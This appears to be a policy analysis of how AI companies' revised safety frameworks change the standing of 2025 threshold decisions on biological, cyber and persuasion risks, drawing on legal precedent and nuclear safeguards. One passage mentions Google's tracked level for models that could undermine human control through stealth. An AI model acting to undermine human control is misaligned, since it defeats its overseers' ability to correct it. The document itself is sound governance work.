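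- **Standard of proof.** The company now requires safeguards only if it can show that the model is *above* the threshold. The original range starts at 17, so it can't, and the model needs no safeguards.
- **Consequence.** The company still can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, but it has halved its list of safeguards.

The model is the same in all four cases.

A revision can change which evidence counts, even though old test results stay the same. Google, for example, now allows itself to judge whether a model has reached its AI research levels partly by how much Google's own research has sped up. It reasons that outsiders may try harder than Google to get help with dangerous biology or hacking from a model, but probably won't put much more effort than Google into AI research.

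### Seven kinds of revision

The effect of a revision on an old decision depends on what the company changed and on what it had decided:

| Kind of revision | Example | Effect on the old decision |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | OpenAI reuses its High definition for biology and chemistry, word for word, as "Tier 2" in its 2026 legal framework | It carries over |
| Widened | OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold went from all software to many critical systems | "Reached" and "can't rule it out" carry over, but "not reached" may not |
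| Narrowed | Anthropic took nuclear and radiological weapons out of its basic weapons threshold | "Not reached" carries over, but the other verdicts may not |
| Split | Anthropic divided its AI research threshold in two | "Not reached" covers both halves, but "reached" leaves open which half |
| Removed | Google dropped its level for helping experts develop new biological threats | There is nothing left to compare it with |
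| Proof standard changed | Anthropic dropped the rule that an undecided case requires stronger safeguards | Definite findings stand, but doubt no longer triggers safeguards |
| Consequence changed | Google recommended stronger security for its CBRN level without rewording the level | The verdict stands, but different safeguards follow |

Changing a threshold's definition affects a precautionary decision in the same way as a positive finding. If a company can't rule out that a model meets a strict definition, it can't rule out that the model meets a looser one either. But if the company makes the definition stricter, the old evidence may be enough to show that the model doesn't meet it. The precautionary decisions of 2025 are therefore most likely to change if the definitions become stricter.

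Revisions often widen a threshold in some ways and narrow it in others. Google extended its CBRN level to attackers with medium resources, which widened it, but also began to require additional expected harm at severe scale, which may have narrowed it. After a change like that, an evaluator has to go back to the test results to see whether an earlier determination still holds.

Each rerun below uses the evidence the company had when it made its decision and takes the other three parts from the text being applied.

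### Claude Opus 4 under Anthropic's version 3.4

The basic weapons threshold in Anthropic's current policy covers significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Removing nuclear and radiological weapons from the definition makes little difference to the Opus 4 determination, because the evidence that worried Anthropic was about biology. The requirement that the model also help with deployment matters more, because participants in the main trial only planned how they would acquire a weapon.

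Anthropic also explains in a footnote to this policy that "catastrophic risk" generally refers to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". If the meaning of "catastrophic damages" is equally strict, a weapon that could kill several thousand people might not count. Anthropic gives COVID-19 as the yardstick for the higher weapons threshold but gives none for the basic one.

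The published results don't rule out that Opus 4 could help with deployment or with more destructive weapons, so the narrower wording doesn't by itself put the model below the threshold.

The bigger problem is that the basic threshold no longer has a 2023 baseline. Anthropic would still be unable to rule out that a model from May 2025 gives significant help compared with the tools of 2023. But the same model probably adds very little to what people can do with the AI models available in late 2026, so an evaluator could reasonably place it below the threshold.

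Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, doubt about whether a model had crossed the threshold was enough to require ASL-3, but it no longer is. If the company used the 2025 evidence to compare Opus 4 with 2023 tools, it still wouldn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the current policy has no rule for that case.

The safeguards would probably stay anyway. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 safeguards, and it now uses the original package as a minimum. For instance, its classifiers must be at least as robust as its "initial Constitutional Classifiers".

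We can't tell whether the 2025 determinations would come out the same under today's definitions, mainly because the baseline is unknown. If Anthropic chose one, readers would probably learn of it from a Risk Report, and GovAI noted that these reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

Anthropic's 2025 finding that Opus 4 fell below CBRN-4, its higher weapons threshold, is much more likely to hold under today's definitions. The threshold that replaced CBRN-4 covers models that can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon. Deloitte's biosecurity staff found that Opus 4 made errors serious enough to stop many people from succeeding, so it almost certainly couldn't replace such a specialist.

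### ChatGPT agent under OpenAI's current definition

OpenAI has not changed its definition of the High threshold since it made the decision. The comparison is still with the tools of 2021, so the much better AI models available now do not change the baseline.

OpenAI has since published examples of what its levels mean in practice in its Frontier Governance Framework. Tier 2, the equivalent of High, includes information comparable to talking with a subject-matter expert, along with "accurate and successful troubleshooting". Tier 1, the level below, includes minor uplift and lower barriers for experts.

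ChatGPT agent fits partly into each tier. It beat a strong PhD-level expert on tacit knowledge, which points to Tier 2, but did worse than the median scientist at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The specialists who tried it thought it would most help people with laboratory experience, which seems closer to Tier 1. The new examples make the definition easier to picture, but they don't confirm that the model met it or show that the precaution was unnecessary.

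**Standard of proof.** In July 2025, OpenAI treated the agent as High without a written rule requiring it. In the 2026 document, OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution" when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold. This describes past conduct and is not quite a promise, though OpenAI followed the same practice with Astra.

**Consequence.** A High model still needs safeguards against misuse before release, and security to protect its weights.

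All four parts point to the same decision, though the new framework that OpenAI has promised may change the definition of High.

### ChatGPT agent under the 2023 beta

OpenAI's first framework had two criteria for rating a model High, and a model had to meet only one. One criterion was enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat. ChatGPT agent probably doesn't meet it, because specialists found no significant uplift in designing new threats.

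The other was to give someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, enough extra help to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI didn't test the agent's effect on novices. It also didn't specify the baseline for "meaningfully improved" help. Its definition of Low suggests one by mentioning textbooks and search engines, but it refers to "existing resources", which get better every year.

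The evidence fits Medium fairly well. A model was Medium if it helped existing experts create a known threat, for instance by supplying tacit knowledge. The specialists reported something close to this, except that some of the people they expected to benefit were still graduate students.

So the agent would have been at least Medium, and possibly High. It's impossible to say which without knowing how much the agent helps novices. The beta also covered nuclear and radiological threats, and the biological tests can't show how the agent would rate on those. OpenAI could have rated the agent High as a precaution without answering these questions. But it could have done the same for o3, which had similar scores, and three months earlier it had placed o3 below High under the newer text.

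A High label would have made less difference under OpenAI's 2023 framework than it did in 2025. The 2023 framework let OpenAI release a model if it scored Medium or lower with its safeguards in place. ChatGPT agent was trained to refuse dangerous requests, so it would probably have met that condition whatever it scored without safeguards. A High score without safeguards would still have required OpenAI to tailor its security against theft to the model.

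### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think under Google's version 3.1

In August 2025, Google decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1, but left open whether it had reached the level itself. Each of these conclusions needs to be checked separately against today's definitions.

Under Google's current framework, an alert threshold may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, but the framework doesn't include the CBRN threshold itself. Gemini 3 Pro beat Deep Think on a set of biology questions without setting off the alert. Google may have raised the threshold, or Gemini 3 Pro may be better at biology questions without being more useful to an attacker, since experts saw only minimal uplift from it. It's therefore impossible to tell whether Deep Think would set off the alert today without the current threshold and the experts' numerical estimates for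 Deep Think.

The capability level now covers uplift for attackers with low to medium resources if it adds expected harm at severe scale. Google's experts considered attackers with few resources, so their estimates may not show how much a better-funded group would gain. The evidence from August 2025 is not enough to tell whether the determination would be the same today.

Google's later analysis found that Deep Think had not met the level. If that analysis used the wording of version 3.0, the finding still holds under version 3.1, which kept that wording. If it used the older wording, someone still has to check whether Deep Think meets the level for medium-resourced attackers. Deep Think probably falls below the level under either definition, but Google could confirm which one it used by publishing a single sentence.

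In version 3.1, Google sets out when it will accept the risk from a model that has reached a level and from one that has not, but for CBRN weapons it has no separate rule for a model it is unsure about. An alert still leads to a response plan. For stealth and situational awareness, Google included "cannot rule out" in the definition of the tracked level, so doubt about whether a model could undermine human control can be enough to reach it. If Google had defined the CBRN level the same way, Deep Think would probably have reached it in August 2025.

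Reaching the CBRN level now calls for stronger protection against model theft than it did in 2025. But Google can accept weaker safeguards against misuse if other companies' public models are equally capable and poorly protected. It may be easier to argue that Deep Think meets this condition in late 2026 than it was at launch.

Google published no estimate of how much Deep Think would help with less destructive attacks, so it is also impossible to tell whether the model reaches the new CBRN tracked level.

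### An old persuasion rating under the 2026 manipulation category

In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion. That rating can't be reassessed under OpenAI's 2026 framework, because the framework doesn't describe what a model would have to do to reach its harmful manipulation tier.

The old evidence would be only partly useful even if OpenAI defined a tier. OpenAI measured whether GPT-4o changed people's opinions, which doesn't show whether the model manipulated them or persuaded them with good arguments.

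There is also no standard of proof to apply. OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release, so no test score would change the consequence.

The result is undecidable because a definition is missing, not a fact about GPT-4o. Google's manipulation level, by contrast, does provide a definition to apply. It requires a model to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in severe harm. GPT-4o was not more persuasive than the professional writers overall, so it would probably fall short, though someone could dispute that conclusion.

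### The results together

| Old decision | Text used for the rerun | Result | What is missing | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: can't rule out CBRN-3 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Undecidable | The baseline for "significantly help" | ASL-3 probably stays, but doubt alone no longer requires it |
| ChatGPT agent: treated as High | OpenAI, version 2 (current) | Same | Nothing | Same |
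| ChatGPT agent: treated as High | OpenAI, 2023 beta | Undecidable between Medium and High | A test of how much it helps novices | Release probably allowed either way |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: alert reached | Google, version 3.1 | Undecidable | The current alert threshold and the experts' estimates | A response plan |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: capability level undecided | Google, version 3.1 | Undecidable on the original evidence; probably below it after later analysis | The wording used in the later analysis | Stronger security if Google treats it as reaching the level |
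| GPT-4o: Medium for persuasion | OpenAI, 2026 legal framework | Undecidable | Any description of the tier | Monitoring after release |

The revisions haven't clearly reversed any of the 2025 determinations, but they have left most of them impossible to check against today's definitions using public documents. Outsiders therefore can't confirm a suspicion that a company loosened its rules to get a different answer, and the company's defenders can't show that the answer would have been the same.

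### Which parts have lasted?

The evidence has held up best, because a test result means the same thing after a definition changes. Most of the useful steps in these reruns depended on an old test result. But companies collected evidence for the questions they were asking at the time, and a sound result may not help answer a slightly different one. Anthropic's main trial was about acquiring a weapon, and Google's experts considered attackers with few resources.

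The safeguards have lasted nearly as well, sometimes longer than the reasons for them. Google kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro even though it didn't trigger the alert, and OpenAI was still applying its High safeguards for biology to new models in August 2026. Anthropic kept ASL-3 and made it the minimum for its higher weapons threshold. Keeping these systems is presumably much cheaper than building them was, and removing them would be hard to explain.

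The standard of proof changed in opposite directions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic was the only one of the three companies whose policy plainly made doubt a sufficient reason for safeguards, and it dropped that rule nine months after using it. OpenAI first took a precaution without a rule for doing so, then described the practice in writing.

The definitions have been the least durable part. Google replaced the wording behind the Deep Think alert in 52 days, Anthropic replaced CBRN-3 in nine months, and OpenAI abolished its persuasion scale eight months after rating GPT-4o. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is the exception, and the ChatGPT agent determination is so easy to rerun largely because that threshold uses a fixed comparison with 2021. Anthropic could make the Opus 4 determination much easier to rerun by specifying a comparison year in its basic threshold, as it already has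 in the higher one.

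## Do changed definitions weaken early determinations as precedents?

Changed definitions weaken the 2025 determinations as precedents, mostly as evidence of where a threshold lies. They weaken the practice of applying safeguards when tests are inconclusive less, since a company can follow that practice under almost any wording. But the determinations were poor evidence of where the thresholds lie even before any company revised its definitions.

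Courts have long relied on old decisions while the rules around them change. Legal writers disagree about how well this works, but the distinctions they draw help in judging which objections to the 2025 determinations are serious.

### What makes a past decision a precedent?

Following a precedent is different from learning from experience. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, describes boiling an egg for six minutes, liking the result, and boiling the next one for six minutes too. The cook has learned something, but the first egg doesn't oblige him to do anything. A court follows a precedent when it decides a case the same way *because* of the earlier decision, even if its judges now think that decision was wrong. (Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, had already written about this in a 1987 article called "Precedent".)

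The usual defense of repeating a decision one believes to be wrong is that people need to be able to plan. The American judge Louis Brandeis thought that in most matters settling a question is more important than settling it correctly.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no authority above them whose decisions they must follow, as lower courts must follow higher ones. At most, each company's own past decisions could bind it, as a supreme court's do. A supreme court can overrule itself, but it is supposed to have a better reason than believing it got the earlier case wrong. The US Supreme Court asks for a "special justification".

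A later court also has to know which part of the earlier decision is binding. Traditionally this is the holding, the rule or reason that produced the result. Other remarks, called dicta, aren't binding. The distinction is unclear, and in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, Capps (2026) points to a continuing dispute over whether a precedent's authority comes from the holding alone.

Then the court has to decide whether the two cases are similar enough. In 1916, New York's highest court held the carmaker Buick liable to a Mr. MacPherson after a defective wheel on his car broke, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. Suppose a woman in New York later falls ill because there was a dead snail in her bottle of ginger beer, as happened to a Mrs. Donoghue in Scotland. She can rely on the Buick case against the manufacturer if it was about consumer products with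 hidden defects, but not if it was about dangerous machines.

Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so the facts alone don't settle whether to treat them alike. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer calls the maxim about treating like cases alike almost empty until someone supplies a test of likeness. He advises looking at the reason the court gave, which is always more general than the case it decided.

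When a statute sets the test for whether two cases are alike, the statute rather than the precedent determines the outcome, according to *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. If the legislature rewrites the statute, courts apply the new text to new cases. The old ruling still settles the dispute between the original parties, and it may help to interpret words that the legislature kept, but it no longer controls the point that changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, consistency is a reason to treat a later case like an earlier one only while the law stays the same.

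### What did the 2025 determinations settle?

A framework is like a statute, and a threshold determination is like a ruling under it. The analogy is close enough to show what kind of ruling each company made.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had passed the threshold, and its policy required ASL-3 in such a case. The decision didn't depend on settling how much the model would help an attacker, so anything Anthropic wrote about that is closer to a passing remark.

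Most court cases create no precedent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because the parties agree on the law and dispute only what happened. The Opus 4 decision was mostly of this kind. Anthropic was unsure how much the model helped people, and a larger trial could have answered that question without clarifying what "significantly help" means. The decision therefore left the threshold as vague as it was before.

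This is the most serious weakness of the precautionary determinations, and later revisions didn't cause it. They may have reduced it, because some definitions are now more exact, and nobody needs an old case to interpret a definition that is exact enough. Anthropic replaced "dramatic acceleration" in AI research with a doubled pace and a worked example, and OpenAI has described what help looks like at each of its tiers.

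But no company has defined its biological threshold that exactly. Even an exact definition doesn't guarantee a clear verdict, as METR's wide estimate of Anthropic's research pace showed.

The rule that doubt is enough to require stricter safeguards is a more promising candidate for a precedent. At Anthropic, though, the rule's authority came from version 2.2 of the policy rather than from the Opus 4 decision. The company effectively repealed the rule by leaving it out of its rewritten policy, so the decision no longer obliges Anthropic to treat the next unclear case the same way.

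OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent looks more like a true precedent, because no written rule required the precaution. The decision introduced the practice, and OpenAI repeated it with GPT-5. In August 2026, OpenAI cited its handling of biology to explain its caution about Astra's hacking abilities. That was an argument by analogy, which is weaker because it only suggests that a similar case deserves similar treatment, whereas a precedent covers cases that are the same in every relevant respect.

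It is hard to tell whether OpenAI was following a precedent with GPT-5 or made the same decision again because the same reasons applied. If GPT-5 was at least as capable as the agent, the evidence alone justified the safeguards. Edmundson (2007), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, calls such results overdetermined, because the precedent and the independent reasons support the same decision. He argues that a precedent can still matter in these cases. It often helps most where judges have no firm view of their own, since it saves them from having to form one. An evaluator who has to decide whether some amount of help is "meaningful" is in the same position.

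A better test would be a case in which a company followed an old decision although the new evidence didn't call for it. Google came close when it kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro, but keeping them was little burden. It would be much stronger evidence if a company delayed a valuable release solely because of an old determination, but no company has done this.

### Refining a rule or replacing it

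Courts can distinguish a precedent, which falls between following it and overruling it. Stevens (2016), a doctoral thesis on precedent, gives the example of a restaurant owner who throws out a dog and tells the staff to do the same in future. If a customer later comes in with a guide dog, a waiter who lets it stay makes an exception to the rule, while one who starts letting in all dogs replaces the rule.

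Stevens also gives a formal version, taken from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If the old rule is "if A, B and C, then X", a court that distinguishes it may add a condition, giving "if A, B, C and D, then X", but may not remove A, B or C. The narrower rule must also produce the old result in the old case, so the owner's dog still has to stay outside.

Some revisions pass this test. In July 2026, Anthropic mainly added conditions to its threshold for accelerated AI research, so any earlier finding that a model fell short would still hold. But when Anthropic rewrote its higher weapons threshold in May 2026, it replaced one requirement (damage far beyond that of COVID-19) with another (substituting for scarce experts).

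The basic weapons threshold, which matters most for the Opus 4 decision, is harder to classify. Anthropic narrowed it by requiring a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A refinement can narrow a rule, but the new wording must still lead to safeguards for Opus 4, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether it does. Outsiders therefore can't say whether Anthropic refined the rule behind its first determination or overruled it.

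The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, whom Stevens criticizes, reject this distinction. They argue that any change to a rule creates a new rule, so distinguishing a precedent is overruling it on a small scale. Leiter (2022), a legal philosopher, doubts that precedents bind courts much. He argues that a judge who wants to avoid a precedent can often find a legitimate difference between the cases, because the law hardly restricts which similarities count. If he is right about judges, who have to answer opposing lawyers and publish their opinions, the problem must be worse for companies.

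One restriction on distinguishing would still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account of precedent in which a later court can't rely on a factor that was already present in the earlier case, because that would imply that the earlier court got it wrong. Suppose Anthropic tests a new model, gets results like those for Opus 4, and wants to release it with ordinary protections. It couldn't fairly object that its trial was small and covered only planning, since both were already true in May 2025. It could cite a new laboratory study showing that models barely help novices, if it had one. Anyone can apply this check to a published decision without knowing the company's motives.

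### Can a company be its own court?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each write their own rules, interpret them, and apply them to their own products. *The Morality of Law* (Fuller, 1969) includes "Congruence between Official Action and Declared Rule" among the things that make law possible. Citizens can point out a mismatch when an official ignores a published rule, but a company that controls both the rule and the conduct can remove the mismatch by changing the rule. Critics suspected, without proof, that Anthropic had done this with its security standard in May 2025.

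Defenders of the companies can reply that courts also make rules while applying them. Much of the law on contracts and negligence in England and the United States grew out of court decisions. Stevens explains that this can work better than writing every rule in advance, because legislators can't foresee every situation, while judges can adjust the rule as real cases come before them.

But her argument depends on many judges examining the rule over time. If one judge could create a rule with a single decision, we would have little reason to expect it to be better than a legislator's. Only one company applies a framework, and it has decided only a handful of cases. Judges also normally decide other people's disputes, while a company that finds its own model dangerous may lose a great deal of money. Outside reviewers such as METR add other perspectives, but they can't overrule the company. The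 comparison with courts therefore supports revising a framework in light of experience, but not leaving the revision to the company alone.

Edmundson quotes a test of Schauer's, under which a court has a duty to follow precedent only if it needs a better reason to depart from an earlier decision than its belief that the decision was wrong. None of the three frameworks requires such a reason for departing from an old determination, so by this test none of the companies has committed itself to following its own precedents. Each may still follow them out of habit or caution. Edmundson warns against dismissing weak norms, and a company that has to explain in public why this year's model gets less protection than last year's is under some pressure to stay consistent.

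### Lost categories and a common core

A company can also remove a category, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Old ratings in a removed category stay on the record, but no new models will be rated in it. Google also removed its level for helping experts develop new biological threats, but it hadn't announced that any model had reached that level, so no positive decision was lost.

The biological thresholds behind the 2025 determinations have changed less. All three companies still have a threshold for models that help people with little expertise or modest resources carry out a biological attack. OpenAI has kept its wording, while Anthropic and Google have changed theirs but kept the subject. A reader of the Opus 4 decision can still recognize the danger that worried Anthropic.

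This common core settles clear cases, but those don't need a precedent. A model that reliably guides a beginner from the first idea to a mass-casualty attack would meet every version of every company's threshold, and a model that fails school biology would meet none. The precautionary decisions concerned the 2025 models, which were hard cases. Hard cases can depend on details that did change, such as the year of the comparison or whether the model must also help with spreading the pathogen.

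Old cases can help a company while it redrafts the edges of a threshold. Sherwin (2006) argues that looking at past decisions helps judges foresee the consequences of a proposed rule, even if they have no good reason to follow those decisions. Anthropic could have applied each draft of its new threshold to its Opus 4 results and published the answers. This would have taken perhaps a page and shown readers concretely what the new wording meant.

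### Changes close to the moment of decision

The timing of the revisions looks suspicious. All three companies rewrote their frameworks, or promised to, close to a threshold decision, and Anthropic did so more than once.

The timing of the revision, within eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3, could have been a coincidence, because Anthropic revises its policy often. It made eight revisions in the roughly 1,020 days between September 2023 and July 2026. If the dates were random, the chance of at least one revision in those eight days would have been about 6%. This figure is only a rough guide, since critics noticed the date because it looked odd. Anthropic probably revised its policy because the decision was near.

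A company may rewrite a rule to escape it, or because it discovers the rule's flaws when it first has to apply it. Courts regularly revise rules for the second reason, since they can't refine a rule until a case arrives. Revisions would come close to decisions in either case, so their timing can't show which explanation is right. The direction of the change and the company's later conduct are more informative. Anthropic's looser security standard fits the explanation that it rewrote its rules to escape them, but its later announcement that it had met its tightened research threshold counts against that explanation.

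Frequent change does harm whatever the motive. Constancy over time is another of Fuller's requirements. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, no version of Anthropic's policy lasted longer than 43 days, while the company publishes Risk Reports only every three to six months. Many of the changes didn't affect the thresholds, but when they did, the company could replace a definition before reporting on any model under it, leaving no determinations under that definition to serve as precedents.

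Yet Fuller also thought that laws must not demand the impossible. In a passage that Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2022) reproduces, he mentions commanding the impossible right beside laws that "changed every minute". He was quite strict about it: "To command what cannot be done is not to make law", in a line that INFLIBNET's *Lon L. Fuller* quotes. These requirements conflict when a company finds that it can't keep a promise. If Anthropic was right that it couldn't protect its models against states without stopping development for years, then keeping the old policy would have satisfied one requirement and violated the other. (The promise was only impossible to combine with staying competitive, so Fuller might not have accepted the excuse.)

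Writers at GovAI considered three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise and paused. It could have formally kept the promise but used its exception for careless competitors, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they didn't. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they preferred. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version it covered any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and a rule with an exception that wide can remain in force for years without constraining anyone.

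They also warned the industry against settling too early on one approach. This is a good argument for open revision and answers the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't preserve the precedent. In 1954, the US Supreme Court openly overruled its 1896 decision that "separate but equal" facilities for black and white people were constitutional. It had excellent reasons, but the old decision still stopped being a precedent.

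### A threshold that stayed fixed

Nuclear inspectors have used the same threshold for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from peaceful nuclear plants to weapons. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The agency sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It traced these figures to a 1967 United Nations document and has kept them.

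Like the precautionary determinations of 2025, the definition treats doubt as enough, but the IAEA attached a number to the doubt. A plant that can't account for 9 kg of plutonium exceeds the threshold in any country and any year, whoever runs it. According to *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), journalists and policymakers also use these figures as a common measure of how many bombs a country or a terrorist group could make.

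Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called the figures for this common measure "technically indefensible" and asked for a roughly eightfold cut, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb had used about 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity, and American regulators already applied their strictest security rules to 2 kg or more of plutonium.

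The IAEA said that its figures allowed for material lost in manufacturing, and that only countries with nuclear weapons had the techniques to manage with much less. Cochran and Paine replied that those techniques dated from around 1950 and that much of the necessary knowledge had since become public. If they were right, the IAEA's figures, which had stayed fixed, became less accurate as that knowledge spread.

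Their example of a small fuel plant shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Each year, about 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in the plant's equipment, and the operators can measure it only to within 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. With a threshold of 8 kg, inspectors would become seriously concerned after about five years, when the uncertainty reaches 7.5 kg. With a threshold of 1 kg, they would have to ask the plant within the first year to shut down and clean out its equipment.

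This also helps explain why the agency might prefer the higher figure. Cochran and Paine wrote that the reasons given for keeping it included a shortage of money for inspections and the inability of some plants to meet even the existing standard. They were critics, but their appendix lists a 1994 Wall Street Journal headline reporting that the IAEA itself had called its plutonium threshold too high. People worry that AI companies will loosen their thresholds because the safeguards are expensive. The nuclear case suggests that an institution can also refuse to tighten a threshold for that reason, so keeping a threshold unchanged isn't necessarily honest.

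Critics of the AI companies can still point out that the IAEA's threshold was a public number, so two outsiders could identify the error, estimate its size and propose a replacement. Nobody can do this with a threshold defined by the phrase "significantly help".

The case also shows that old records can remain comparable after a revision. If the IAEA had adopted the lower figure in 1995, anyone could have seen from an old record of 5 kg of missing plutonium that the plant was under the old figure and over the new one, without another inspection. This is possible because inspectors record a weight and not just a verdict. Readers can similarly reuse the scores Anthropic published from its main trial of Opus 4. Google kept its experts' estimates for Deep Think private, and their absence weakens that determination as a precedent more than the change in wording does.

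AI companies have a better reason to revise their thresholds than the IAEA would, because the measurement behind an AI threshold can change even if the wording stays the same. A kilogram of plutonium is the same in any year, but a score on a biology test depends on the participants, the other tools they can use, and whether the model has seen the questions before.

### One company, several companies, or a red line

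How much the changed definitions matter depends on what someone wants to do with an old determination.

Using early determinations to guide the same company's later decisions is closest to what courts do when they follow their own decisions, and changed wording is a fairly small obstacle. The company has all its old test results, including the unpublished ones, so it can work out how an earlier model would fare under the new text. The more serious problems are that the company judges its own case and that nothing stops it from departing from a decision it has come to dislike. The argument for open revision is also strongest here, because a company that learns its rule was bad should usually change it, and a habit of giving reasons makes it harder to change good rules for bad reasons.

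One company's determination can't bind another. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* describes a judge who finds a ruling from another state convincing. She may cite it and decide the same way, but she doesn't have to. Anthropic's reasons for ASL-3 might likewise persuade Google. Capps notes that even within one country, scholars disagree about whether court precedents bind officials outside the courts.

The later revisions made determinations harder to compare across companies, but this was already difficult because the companies used different baselines and standards of proof from the start. Precautions applied to three models in one summer therefore don't show that the models were equally dangerous. Comparison is especially hard where a category has been removed, since Google can report on manipulation against a written threshold and OpenAI has no corresponding threshold. It matters less that each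 company judges its own models if they all publish results on the same tests, because readers can then compare those results instead of relying on the companies' verdicts.

**Fixing an international red line.** A red line would be a capability that no developer in any country may build or release. Every objection applies to this use, and the replies are much weaker here. Governments have little reason to accept a line that an American company can redraw by a board vote, even for good reasons. Negotiators could use the common core of the biological thresholds to decide what a red line should be about, but they would also need to know where to put it, and a company's decision that it "can't rule out" that a model has reached a threshold doesn't show them where.

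The significant quantity works as an international threshold, despite its faults, partly because nuclear plant operators can't change it. It also shows how hard a wrong number can be to correct. A company can correct its framework within weeks, but an international body may keep a figure long after critics have attacked it. If negotiators had copied the biological thresholds in force in the summer of 2025, they would have locked in wording that Google and Anthropic both soon replaced.
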